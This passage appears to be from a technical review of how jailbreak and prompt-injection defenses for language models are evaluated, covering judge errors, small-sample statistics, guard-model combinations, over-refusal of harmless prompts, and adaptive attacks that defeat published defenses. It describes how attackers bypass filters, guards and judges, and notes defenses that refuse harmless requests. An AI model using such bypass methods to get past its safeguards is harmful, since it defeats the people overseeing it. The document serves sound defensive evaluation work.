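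Repeated attempts make this worse, because one false alarm in N attempts is enough to mark a goal as jailbroken. With a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, 80 attempts would produce at least one false alarm on about 55% of goals. The audit includes the best-of-N attack, which makes small random changes to a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each score by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. This correction is crude because it ignores missed jailbreaks, but the change in ranking is hard to dismiss.

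The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first. They also offer a set of 41 goals that judges score more accurately, at 70% on average. Testing only on these goals could miss a defense's worst failures, which may involve the kinds of harm that are hard to judge.

Judge errors are simpler to handle when a defense is strong, because the judge flags few answers. If it flags three out of 100, somebody can read all three in a few minutes. Reading a random sample of the other 97 also gives some idea of how many jailbreaks the judge missed. The audit's error rates can't replace this reading, because the audit didn't test any defenses.

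### When the filter and the judge use the same criterion

Judge errors are worst when the defense contains the judge. Suppose a wrapper runs judge J on every answer, passes the answer on if J returns 0, and otherwise returns a refusal that J also labels 0. If the evaluator then scores the output with J, and J gives the same answer the same label both times, the ASR is 0% for any attack, however inaccurate J is.

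Kim and colleagues demonstrated this in their paper on the Purple Problem, which divides a defense into a definition of unsafe output and a mechanism that enforces the definition. In their experiments, output is unsafe if it contains the word "purple". This definition is perfect, so every successful attack is a failure of enforcement, and a filter that searches the output for the word solves the problem.

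A defense can get a perfect score on a benchmark by filtering answers with the benchmark's own scorer, even if that scorer's definition of a bad answer is imperfect. Kim and colleagues showed this with the toxicity section of DecodingTrust, which counts an answer as toxic if Perspective API, an automated text-scoring service, rates it above 0.5. They used the same service and cut-off to filter the answers of five models, replacing every flagged answer with an apology. Toxicity had ranged from 32% for Zephyr to 92.1% for Claude, and it fell to 0% for all five. Scores on SQuAD, a reading test, didn't change. Despite these results, the defense is only as good at detecting toxicity as Perspective API, so it lets through every toxic answer that the service misses.

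Their other example shows that the shared criterion doesn't have to be usable. When they filtered Llama 2's answers on SQuAD with the HarmBench classifier, the classifier rejected 64.3% of them, and the score dropped from 51.7% to 16.8%. The same filter would still get a perfect result on any benchmark that uses this classifier as its judge.

This is why Chao and colleagues bar submitted defenses from using their judge. The rule also covers submitted attacks, which can also exploit the judge by searching for answers that it wrongly accepts. Chao and colleagues reserve the right to inspect submitted jailbreaks by hand and mark entries with many false positives. Mazeika and colleagues similarly call for held-out classifiers, and note that several earlier papers had scored methods with the same metric the methods optimized.

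The ban need not discourage good engineering. If a benchmark's judge is the best available detector of harmful answers, a developer should deploy it, but then somebody has to score the product with a different judge or with people.

Banning one named model also leaves room for a guard that shares some of the judge's mistakes. A developer could train a guard on the judge's labels, or use one whose mistakes happen to resemble the judge's. For example, a system might produce harmful answers to 50 of 100 goals, and its filter might miss five of those answers. A judge that misses 10% of harmful answers independently of the filter would usually find four or five of the five. A judge that misses the same answers as the filter would find none, and the measured ASR would be 0% instead of 4% or 5%.

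*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that judges often make the same errors. Three of its judges were 51% to 59% accurate on the balanced set, but only 17% to 30% accurate on answers that all the other judges had got wrong. So a second judge from a different developer is less independent than it seems. A sample labeled by people is a safer check, especially for answers that passed the filter.

### What zero successes in 100 can mean

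Even with a perfect judge, 100 goals are a small sample. If an attack has a true success rate of p, and goals are independent draws, it fails on all 100 with a probability of (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. A 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is the p at which this probability is 2.5%:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) = 3.6%

A score of 0% is therefore compatible with an attack that works on one goal in 28. The same method gives these intervals for other results:

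| Successes in 100 goals | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.6% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 50 | 39.8% to 60.2% |

On a list of 100 goals, defenses with ASRs of 2% and 5% have heavily overlapping intervals. Comparing them goal by goal is more sensitive, since both faced the same list, but it still can't establish that one is better. The evidence is strongest when the defense with the lower ASR fails only on two of the five goals that defeat the other. The two then differ on just three goals, and if they were equally good, all three would favor the same defense a quarter of the time. A leaderboard ranking of the two would therefore mostly reflect chance. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, count small datasets among several sources of noise that can make it impossible to compare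 defenses fairly.

To push the upper end below 1%, an evaluator would need 368 goals with no successes. The 400 text goals in HarmBench would be enough. Repeating 100 goals four times also gives 400 attempts, but it would not be enough, because attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together and the evaluator therefore has to count goals rather than attempts.

The interval also assumes that the goals are a random sample from a larger population of harmful requests, but people pick a benchmark's goals by hand for variety and clarity. It doesn't account for the judge's errors or the randomness of the defense. Most importantly, it applies only to attacks like those in the run. PAIR's zero successes in 100 against Llama 2 put an upper bound of about 3.6% on its success rate on similar goals, but they put no bound on the success rate of random search.

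## Reading the results: averages, worst cases and the cost to ordinary users

A finished run yields an attack success rate (ASR) for each pair of attack and defense, and somebody then has to decide which defense did best. The answer can depend on how they summarize the figures, as it does in Chao and colleagues' 2024 results for Vicuna. They replayed four stored attacks against the model behind five different wrappers. The last three columns here follow from their figures:

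| Defense on Vicuna | PAIR | GCG | AIM template | Random search | Mean | Worst case | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 80% | 90% | 89% | 82% | 90% | 90% to 100% |
| SmoothLLM | 55% | 4% | 73% | 68% | 50% | 73% | 73% to 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 69% | 3% | 90% | 88% | 62.5% | 90% | 90% to 100% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 17% | 1% | 24% | 10.5% | 24% | 24% to 42% |
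| Synonym substitution | 22% | 11% | 17% | 2% | 13% | 22% | 22% to 52% |
| Removal of non-dictionary words | 61% | 18% | 89% | 91% | 64.8% | 91% | 91% to 100% |

Erase-and-check has the lowest mean. Synonym substitution has the lowest worst case, though only by two goals in 100, which could easily be chance. On GCG alone, the perplexity filter comes first, SmoothLLM second and erase-and-check fourth. A paper that tested only GCG could therefore accurately report that the perplexity filter was the best of the five. But the AIM template gets past that filter on 90% of goals, as often as it works with no defense.

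Each summary fits a different attacker. The mean is the expected success rate of somebody who picks one of the four attacks at random and uses it on every goal. The worst case describes somebody who knows which attack works best against this defense. The last column is for an attacker who tries all four attacks on each goal and needs only one of them to work. These rates always come in the same order:

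mean ≤ worst case ≤ any attack ≤ sum of the individual rates

Against erase-and-check, random search alone succeeds on 24% of the goals, so an attacker who tries all four attacks succeeds on at least that many. The most they can reach is 0 + 17 + 1 + 24 = 42%, if no two attacks succeed on the same goal. Independent successes would give about 38%, but some goals are probably easier than others for every attack, which would lower the figure. An evaluator who keeps the verdict for each goal can count the goals on which at least one attack succeeded. The count should come with a note on queries, since this attacker uses four query budgets. It also includes the judge's false alarms from all four attacks.

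The mean also depends on how many similar attacks are on the list. If Chao and colleagues had added three variants of GCG, and the perplexity filter had stopped them as often as it stopped the original, the filter's mean would have fallen from 62.5% to 37%, but its worst case would have stayed at 90%.

Averaging over models causes a similar problem. Chao and colleagues ran the same tests on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where six of the 12 undefended success rates were already 4% or lower. With SmoothLLM, the mean success rate is 50% on Vicuna but 18% over all four models. Some of that drop is real protection (random search on Llama 2 went from 90% to 0%), and some comes from attacks that rarely or never worked on those models even without a defense. Averaging also hides the fact that the synonym substitution wrapper raised GCG's success rate on GPT-4 from 4% to 15%, perhaps because the changed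 words made some requests harder to recognize as harmful.

These figures are from 2024. In January 2026 the JailbreakBench website still called the benchmark "JailbreakBench-v0". Chao and colleagues had planned to re-test closed models periodically, but the version label doesn't show whether anyone has added or updated results since 2024. Their leaderboard lists an evaluation date for submissions, so readers can check the date before relying on a score.

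Newer leaderboards summarize results differently. Beijing-AISI's *Jailbreak Attack Results Leaderboard* displays results from PandaGuard. It ranks models by lowest score and has separate views for attacks and defenses. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro took less than $300, and as little as $24 in Grok's weakest area. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. A cost estimate can separate models that would all score near 0% or near 100% on a fixed list, though it still depends on which attacks the testers tried.

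### Guards, prompt defenses and layers in CASCADE

Luo and Han's results from 2026 cover newer defenses and, unusually, combinations of them. They ran their five attacks against each defense on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which gives ten cases, and averaged the relative reduction:

average reduction = mean of (ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before

They also measured how each defense changes a model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to ordinary instructions. The table shows every defense they tested alone against the attacks:

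| Defense | Where it acts | Average reduction in ASR | Change in AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Prompt | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Prompt | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Prompt | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Prompt | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| WildGuard | Answer | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| GuardReasoner | Answer | 67.2% | −8.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Answer | 67.0% | −4.1% |
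| YuFeng-XGuard | Answer | 15.8% | −7.4% |
| Self-reminder | Adds text to the prompt | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| In-context defense | Adds text to the prompt | 12.1% | −1.5% |
| RPO | Adds text to the prompt | 2.2% | −16.3% |
| Defensive prompt patch | Adds text to the prompt | 2.1% | −7.1% |

Most guard models reduced attack success far more than any defense that only adds text. RPO, the optimized suffix, reduced it by 2.2% and lowered answer quality more than any other defense in the table. The best text-only combination, refusal examples followed by a self-reminder, reduced attack success by 30.5%. Prompt Guard 2, a guard model with only 86 million parameters, reduced it by 54.0% with almost no loss in answer quality.

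Several guards together did better still. With Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard all checking the prompt, the reduction rose to 94.2%. Luo and Han then combined defenses at different stages and recommended one setup for each of three priorities. The last row of this table is the combination with the highest reduction they measured:

| Combination | Average reduction in ASR | Change in AlpacaEval score | Parameters in the guards | Added delay |
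|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security: Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard on the prompt, self-reminder, then Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner on the answer | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 s |
| Utility: the same two guards on the prompt, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the answer | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
| Efficiency: Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the prompt | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s |
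| Highest reduction: the efficiency setup, then self-reminder and the three answer guards of the security setup | 98.2% | −14.3% | 30.1 billion | 1.97 s |

The 97.4% reduction is therefore the best result among the recommended setups. Luo and Han chose that setup over the one that reached 98.2% because it preserves more answer quality. Both figures were measured against five fixed attacks, none of which was adapted to the guards.

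### What the average reduction leaves out

Two of the guard combinations have the same average reduction of 86.7% and nearly opposite weaknesses. In this table, each cell gives the remaining ASR on Vicuna and then on GPT-3.5:

| Combination | Adaptive | DSN | Refusal | SeqBreak | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% / 100% | 93% / 94% | 94% / 92% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 95% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the prompt | 0% / 0% | 3% / 3% | 0% / 0% | 9% / 10% | 43% / 57% |
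| Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner on the answer | 3% / 1% | 7% / 7% | 1% / 2% | 53% / 51% | 4% / 2% |
| Security combination (97.4%) | 0% / 0% | 1% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 5% / 6% | 5% / 7% |

ReNeLLM, which has another model rewrite the request, gets past the prompt guards on about half the goals. SeqBreak, which disguises the request, gets past the answer guards just as often. The average alone gives no basis for choosing between the two sets of guards. Layering them works because each set stops most of what the other misses, as the attack-by-attack figures show. On GPT-3.5, an attacker with all five attacks would still succeed on between 7% and 14% of goals, even against the security combination.

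A single case can account for most of an average. In-context defense lowered DSN's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 94% to 1%, a reduction of 99%. Its average reduction over the other nine cases was about 2.5%, and in five of those nine the attack succeeded at least as often as it did without the defense. The published average over all ten cases is 12.1%. Prompt Guard 2's average also combines very different results. The guard stopped Adaptive and Refusal completely, but ReNeLLM's success rate was slightly higher with the guard (94% and 96%) than without it.

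The formula also gives each attack equal weight, however rarely it worked to begin with. Luo and Han tested their three recommendations on newer models with 200 HarmBench goals. They report the following, with the highest remaining ASR taken from their results for each attack:

| Model and combination | Average reduction in ASR | Highest remaining ASR | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Change in AlpacaEval score |
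|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, security | 100.0% | 0% | 7.6% | +1.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, utility | 92.3% | 1% | 8.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, efficiency | 90.4% | 21.5% | 1.2% | −6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, security | 96.3% | 16.5% | 8.0% | −0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, utility | 96.1% | 13% | 7.2% | −2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, efficiency | 84.8% | 57% | 1.2% | −10.1% |

On GPT-5.4-mini, the average reductions for the utility and efficiency setups are two points apart, but their worst cases are 1% and 21.5%. This is because DSN succeeded only four times on the undefended model, while ReNeLLM succeeded 104 times. One surviving DSN success therefore lowers the average reduction by five points, and one surviving ReNeLLM success lowers it by about 0.2. The gap between the setups is much wider when all successes are counted together. The five attacks succeeded 281 times without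 a defense, three times against the utility setup (a 98.9% reduction) and 44 times against the efficiency setup (an 84.3% reduction).

On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the security setup has a slightly higher average reduction than the utility setup, but also a higher worst-case attack success rate. The security setup's individual figures average 96.7%, not the printed 96.3%, so one of the printed figures may be slightly wrong. Only SeqBreak got through the security setup, so that setup's any-attack rate is 16.5%. The utility setup's rate is between 13% and 19%, so the data don't show which setup is safer on this model.

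Query budgets also affect the reduction, since counting any success within the budget can make a partial defense look useless. One run of SeqBreak, for instance, tries each of its three variants once. On Vicuna, self-reminder cut the success rate of a single run from 52% to 31%. Over 12 runs the rate fell only from 100% to 96%, so the published reduction is 4%. For an attacker who has to stop after one run, the reduction would be about 39%.

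Small differences in these tables deserve little trust. If any guard in a chain can reject, adding another should never let more attacks through. Yet Adaptive's success rate was 0% behind the two prompt guards of the utility setup and 3% after Luo and Han added two answer guards. It isn't clear why, and a three-point gap between two defenses may not reflect a real difference either.

### Refusals of harmless requests

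A filter that blocks every prompt would have an ASR of 0% and the best possible rank on each of the summaries above. A leaderboard therefore also needs measurements of how each defense handles prompts from ordinary users.

Chao and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic for each of their 100 harmful goals. For example, one goal concerns setting up a fake charity, and its counterpart asks about businesses that have illegally misused donations. Matching the topics reveals defenses that merely react to keywords. Llama 3 8B judged whether the model had refused. Without a wrapper, Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests and Llama 2 refused more than 60%, so some of Llama 2's low attack success rates came with frequent refusals for ordinary users. The wrappers added little to either model's refusal rate.

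Chao and colleagues flag any submitted defense or model that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. The limit is very lenient, since a wrapper could raise Vicuna's refusal rate from 9% to 90% without being flagged. They intend it as a quick sanity check and recommend proper utility benchmarks alongside it. They concede that some of the harmless requests are borderline and that companies might disagree about them.

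XSTest and OR-Bench are larger collections of harmless requests near the boundary with harmful ones. Luo and Han ran 250 XSTest prompts on the two newer models they tested. Without a defense, neither model refused any. With the security combination, GPT-5.4-mini refused 19 (7.6%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 20 (8.0%). Luo and Han inspected the refusals and attributed them to extreme boundary cases, such as questions about fictional characters' credit card details. They also take the high AlpacaEval scores as a sign that such refusals don't make answers seem worse to users.

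The explanation about boundary cases is plausible, because XSTest consists of prompts that sound harmful, and 8% on XSTest doesn't mean that the defense refuses 8% of normal traffic. The argument from AlpacaEval is weaker. AlpacaEval uses ordinary instructions, so it provides little evidence about the people this defense turns away, whose questions merely sound dangerous.

### Answer quality, delay and memory

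In AlpacaEval, a judge model, here Llama 3.1 70B, picks the better of two answers to the same instruction, one from the tested system and one from a fixed reference model. A statistical model then estimates how often the tested system would win if answer length did not affect the judge's choice. Undefended GPT-4o scored 80.2. Luo and Han report relative changes, so a 9.2% drop would lower that score to about 73.

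The two kinds of test can rank defenses differently by their effect on ordinary users. In the table for newer models, the efficiency setup refuses only 1.2% of the XSTest prompts, by far the least of the three, but has the largest loss on AlpacaEval. It consists of two prompt guards, which can change an answer only by blocking the request, so the loss suggests that they block a fair number of everyday instructions that XSTest doesn't represent. On GPT-5.4-mini, the security combination refuses many XSTest prompts but scores slightly better on AlpacaEval than no defense. Luo and Han think the self-reminder may lead the model to answer more clearly.

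Counting refusals also misses answers that a defense has made worse. Luo and Han used AlpacaEval scores to pick four of their six single prompt-changing defenses for the attack tests. They picked RPO, which lost 16.3%, but not SmoothLLM, so SmoothLLM must have lost at least that much. Chao and colleagues, who counted only refusals, found that SmoothLLM didn't substantially increase them. The two studies used different models and settings, but a model could well answer a prompt full of random characters badly without refusing. Because SmoothLLM wasn't picked, Luo and Han publish no attack results for it, and its absence from their tables isn't evidence about its security.

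For CASCADE's main results, Luo and Han measured attack success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and answer quality on Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. No single system had both a 97.4% reduction in attack success and a 9.2% loss in answer quality. The later tests on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are better in this respect because they measure everything on the same model.

For delay, they compared Llama 3.1 8B's average response time on AlpacaEval with and without each defense. Most of the delay in the security setup comes from GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard checked the answer, adding GuardReasoner raised the delay from 0.13 to 1.85 seconds. A negative delay isn't always an improvement, because a defense can save time by making the model answer less. Self-reminder cut the average response time by 0.51 seconds,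 presumably because the model wrote less, and a guard that blocks a prompt saves all the time the model would have spent answering it. The averages also leave out the wait that answer guards add in products that display text as the model writes it. To use such a guard safely, the product has to hold the text back until the guard has read it.

Luo and Han estimate memory by adding up the parameters of all the guards. The guards in the security setup total 43.1 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the 8-billion-parameter model in the delay test. That would add little to the memory a company needs to run a very large model, but it would be most of the memory needed to run and protect a small one. The estimate can be too high. For the setup with the 98.2% reduction, Luo and Han count WildGuard twice because it checks both the prompt and the answer. A server that loads it once would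 need to hold 23.1 billion parameters instead of 30.1 billion.

### Comparing filters at the same false-positive rate

When a filter blocks prompts that score above a threshold, lowering the threshold stops more attacks and more harmless prompts. Comparing two filters at their default settings therefore mixes up how well they tell attacks from harmless prompts with how strict their developers chose to be. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this:

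| Filter and setting (invented) | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A, default threshold | 90% | 10% |
| Filter B, default threshold | 80% | 1% |
| Filter A, threshold adjusted | 60% | 1% |
| Filter B, threshold adjusted | 95% | 10% |

At their default settings, filter A leaves an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% and filter B leaves 20%, so a leaderboard sorted by ASR would rank A first. But A is ahead only because its developer set it to block ten times as many harmless prompts. When both filters are set to the same false-positive rate (the share of harmless prompts a filter blocks), B blocks more attacks, whether that rate is A's default or B's.

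The difference is large in practice because most prompts are harmless. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts are attacks, then at default settings A stops 90 attacks and blocks 9,990 harmless prompts, while B stops 80 attacks and blocks 999 harmless prompts. Choosing A would stop ten more attacks but refuse about 9,000 more harmless prompts.

To compare filters fairly, an evaluator picks a false-positive rate acceptable for the product, sets each filter's threshold to match it on one sample of harmless prompts, and measures the actual rate on another. Both samples should resemble the product's real traffic. Trying several rates is useful because one filter may be better at 1% and another at 10%. Some guards return only a label, but with open weights the evaluator can often use the guard's probability for "unsafe" as a score.

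The CASCADE recommendations aren't matched in this way. On GPT-5.4-mini, the security and utility setups refuse nearly the same share of XSTest prompts, so comparing their attack results is reasonable. The efficiency setup refuses far fewer. Its worst case of 21.5% might be lower if its guards were as strict as those in the other two setups, although its AlpacaEval loss suggests there isn't much room to tighten them.

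### Questions for a leaderboard row

- When did the test take place, and on which exact versions of the model and the defense? Fang and colleagues warn that robustness figures can quickly go out of date.
- Did the evaluators replay stored prompts, re-run the attack algorithms on the defended system, or design attacks for this defense?
- What did each attack, and the plain request, score on the same model without the defense?
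- Does the headline figure give the mean, the worst case or the any-attack rate, and are the results for each attack available? For a relative reduction, how many successes did each attack start with?
- How many attempts did the attacker get at each goal?
- Which judge scored the row? *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six common judges with human labels, points out that they build in different definitions of success. Luo and Han checked their own judge by hand and found it right on 82% of sampled outputs from undefended systems and 90% from defended ones.
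- Did anyone use the tested model to create or tune the attacks? *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, excludes such models because the attacks would be unfairly strong against them. Version 1.1 will match models by checkpoint, so that one can't slip through under a different service name.
- How many harmless requests did the defended system refuse, from which collection, and how many did the same model refuse without the defense? Did competing filters have the same false-positive rate?
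- Do the figures for answer quality, delay and memory come from the system that faced the attacks?
- Which defenses did the evaluators drop before the attack tests, and on what grounds?

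## What happened when high-scoring defenses met attacks designed for them

Luo and Han chose their attacks without regard to the guards they were testing. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead took 12 published defenses and picked, for each one, the attack they thought most likely to break it. They published the study at USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference.

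Four kinds of attacker targeted the defenses. Each repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the defended system's responses, kept the most promising prompts and built the next ones from those.

- Gradients. This attack is GCG, which the team ran only against RPO, the optimized safety suffix.
- Reinforcement learning. An attacker model writes a prompt, sees the defended system's reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session and 32 sessions per test case. Training then adjusts the attacker model toward whatever scored well. The team also gave it the methods section of the paper that proposed the defense.
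- Search. One language model rewrites promising prompts and another rates the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
- People. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defense at all, not how much computing power that would take, so they allowed plenty of it.

The study tested only two of the 12 defenses, RPO and circuit breakers, against jailbreaks, using goals from HarmBench. The other ten defend against prompt injection. The team tested eight of those on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent reads messages and files that may contain an attacker's instructions. An attack succeeds there if the agent follows those instructions, for example by sending an e-mail. The team mostly kept the test from each defense's original paper and warns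 that scores are not necessarily comparable across defenses. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about how researchers test defenses than about jailbreak defenses.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) attacked a pipeline that filters both input and output. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) re-tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) ran two published attacks against several guards and the paper's own defense.

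The table gives attack success rates, except in the first cell for RPO. Defenses marked "injection" were tested on AgentDojo, using Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the row lists another model. "Re-run" marks published attacks that the researchers did not adapt to the defense.

| Defense | Fixed or weak attacks | Attacks on the defended system | Attacker's access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO, an optimized suffix | Success cut by 2.2% on average in Luo and Han's suite | 96% and 98% | Gradients for the first, output probabilities for the second | Nasr and colleagues |
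| Circuit breakers, trained into the model | 3.8% and 9.8% on two models in Zou and colleagues' tests | 100% | Output probabilities | Nasr and colleagues |
| Spotlighting, markers in the prompt (injection) | 28% | 99% | Replies and tool calls | Nasr and colleagues |
| Prompt sandwiching, a repeated request (injection) | 21% | 95% | Replies and tool calls | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign, a specially trained Llama 3.3 (injection) | 5% | 96% | Replies and tool calls | Nasr and colleagues |
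| Protect AI, a classifier (injection) | 15% | 90% | Replies, tool calls and the classifier's score | Nasr and colleagues |
| PromptGuard, a classifier (injection) | 26% | 94% | As for Protect AI | Nasr and colleagues |
| Model Armor, Google's commercial filter (injection) | 28% | 90% | As for Protect AI | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard, a classifier (injection) | 0% | 71% | As for Protect AI | Nasr and colleagues |
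| MELON on Llama 3.3, a second run as a check (injection) | 23% | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design | Replies and tool calls | Nasr and colleagues |
| Prompted filters on input and output | 0% | 71% | Replies, and which component blocked a prompt | McKenzie and colleagues |
| The same filters | 0% | 33% | A similar pipeline to practise on | McKenzie and colleagues |
| JBShield, detector only | 0% | 53% | Model weights and detector settings | Derya and Sunar |
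| JBShield with its mitigation step | 0% | 31% | Model weights and detector settings | Derya and Sunar |
| RTV, a proposed replacement for JBShield | 0% | 7% | Model weights and detector settings | Derya and Sunar |
| Llama Guard 3, a guard model | 8% | 98% and 40% (re-run) | Replies | Le and colleagues |
| SafeHarbor, a guard with stored safety rules | 10% | 93% and 35% (re-run) | Replies | Le and colleagues |
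| SED, rules learned from past attacks | 3% | 18% and 8% (re-run) | Replies | Le and colleagues |

### Safety prompts

The gradient attack succeeded against RPO 96% of the time, and the reinforcement-learning attack 98%. But RPO is a poor example of a high-scoring defense failing against attacks designed for it, because it also did very little against Luo and Han's fixed suite. A varied list of ordinary attacks can expose a defense this weak.

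Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, such as a document or a tool's output, so the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack succeeded in 100% of scenarios with no defense, 99% with spotlighting and 95% with sandwiching. The human competitors produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

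The results for GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, are less one-sided. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defense, 69% with sandwiching and 47% with spotlighting. The 28-point drop with spotlighting, measured over 80 scenarios, is too large to be sampling error alone. But the search ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues report high variance between runs. They conclude that prompt defenses add no robustness, which fits the results for their other three models better than those for GPT-5 Mini.

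AgentDojo's fixed attack, a single template, never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without any of the seven defenses tested. A developer who used only that template could have credited any of the seven with a perfect score.

### Defenses trained into the model

The reinforcement-learning attack reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. Schwinn had earlier reached 100% with only three modifications to an attack from the original evaluation, according to Derya and Sunar, but that attack changes the vectors inside the model, so only someone with the weights can use it. The newer attack uses ordinary text, though its scoring still relied on the probability the model gives to a harmful answer, which many commercial services don't reveal.

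Nasr and colleagues also cite *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li et al., 2024). A harness that accepts only single prompts cannot reproduce multi-turn attacks.

StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model to ignore instructions that arrive inside data. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case the team tried. The MetaSecAlign results are more informative because the team also tested the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, from which MetaSecAlign was trained. The special training cut the fixed template's success rate from 35% to 5%, but lowered the search attack's rate only from 100% to 96%. It also slowed the search, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37, counting only scenarios in which the attack eventually worked. However, 37 queries is still few for an automated attacker.

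### Guards and filters

The four classifiers in the study read text from outside sources and flag anything that looks like an injection. Three, including PromptGuard, let the search attack through in at least 90% of the scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers of the human competition used Prompt Guard 2, which had roughly halved jailbreak success in Luo and Han's fixed suite.

PIGuard did best, with an attack success rate of 71%. It lowered the search attack's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points on all four models. But with PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, down from 74% without a defense. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would still protect the agent if somebody tuned the classifier to a practical false-positive rate, but they did not test this.

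#### A pipeline with two filters

McKenzie and colleagues, most of them at FAR.AI, built a pipeline that resembles the layered safeguards of large AI companies. They put an input filter and an output filter around the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. The best filter was Gemma 2, a small general-purpose model, prompted with a few labelled examples. It beat purpose-built guard models, including one Google had trained from the same base model.

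The team first ran three published attacks that were not designed to bypass the filters. The strongest, PAP, rephrases a request using persuasion techniques. With 40 tries per goal, it succeeded on none of the goals in ClearHarm, a set of requests for severely harmful information. The team then developed an attack on each component in turn and combined them into one attack, which succeeded on 71% of the same goals.

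Several details affect how to interpret the 71% success rate. The team set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless prompts, which is stricter than most products could tolerate. This helped the defense, but knowing which component had blocked a prompt helped the attacker. Preparing the attack took 507 hours on H100 graphics processors. The 71% came from the best of four finished versions, all developed on the same goals used for scoring. Their success rates differed considerably, so an attacker with a single attempt at building one might do worse.

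In a second test, the attacker developed the attack on a pipeline with different filters and then used it on the target. This took only 15 processor hours and succeeded on 33% of the goals. McKenzie and colleagues present it as an attack without direct access to the target, but they chose which versions to use by trying them on the target's separate components. A real outsider would therefore have somewhat less information.

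The pipeline still gave some protection, since even the 71% attack succeeded less often than PAP had on the undefended model, mainly because the extra text needed to get past the filters made PAP less persuasive. The transferred attack would also fail against an output filter that checks the answer as the model writes it, as some products' filters do. McKenzie and colleagues report finding weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time. This is evidence that the approach carried over to real products in 2025, but it doesn't measure current ones, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer models.

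#### Guard models against attacks that learn from the replies

Le and colleagues put Llama Guard 3 in front of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model from 2026. Stored attack prompts from HarmBench succeeded 26% of the time without the guard and 8% with it. They then ran the attacks AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which rewrite their prompts based on the defended system's replies.

AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 98.0% of the time without the guard and 97.9% with it. X-Teaming, which works over several turns of conversation, fell from 50% to 40%. The guard stopped about two thirds of the stored attacks that had succeeded without it, a fifth of those from X-Teaming and almost none of those from AutoDAN-Turbo. SafeHarbor, which looks up relevant safety rules for each request, followed the same pattern.

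Le and colleagues call these attacks adaptive, but they are existing attacks re-run against the guard. An attack written for this guard could succeed where X-Teaming failed. The result is useful because it shows that a harness already containing AutoDAN-Turbo could have found this weakness without any new research.

How much the guard helps also depends on the model it protects. On Kimi K3, another open-weight model, Llama Guard 3 cut X-Teaming's success rate from 28% to 16%. On GLM-5.2, the rate only fell from 15.6% to 14.9%. Testing on Kimi K3 alone would have suggested that the guard stops nearly half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

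#### A new list of prompts for old wrappers

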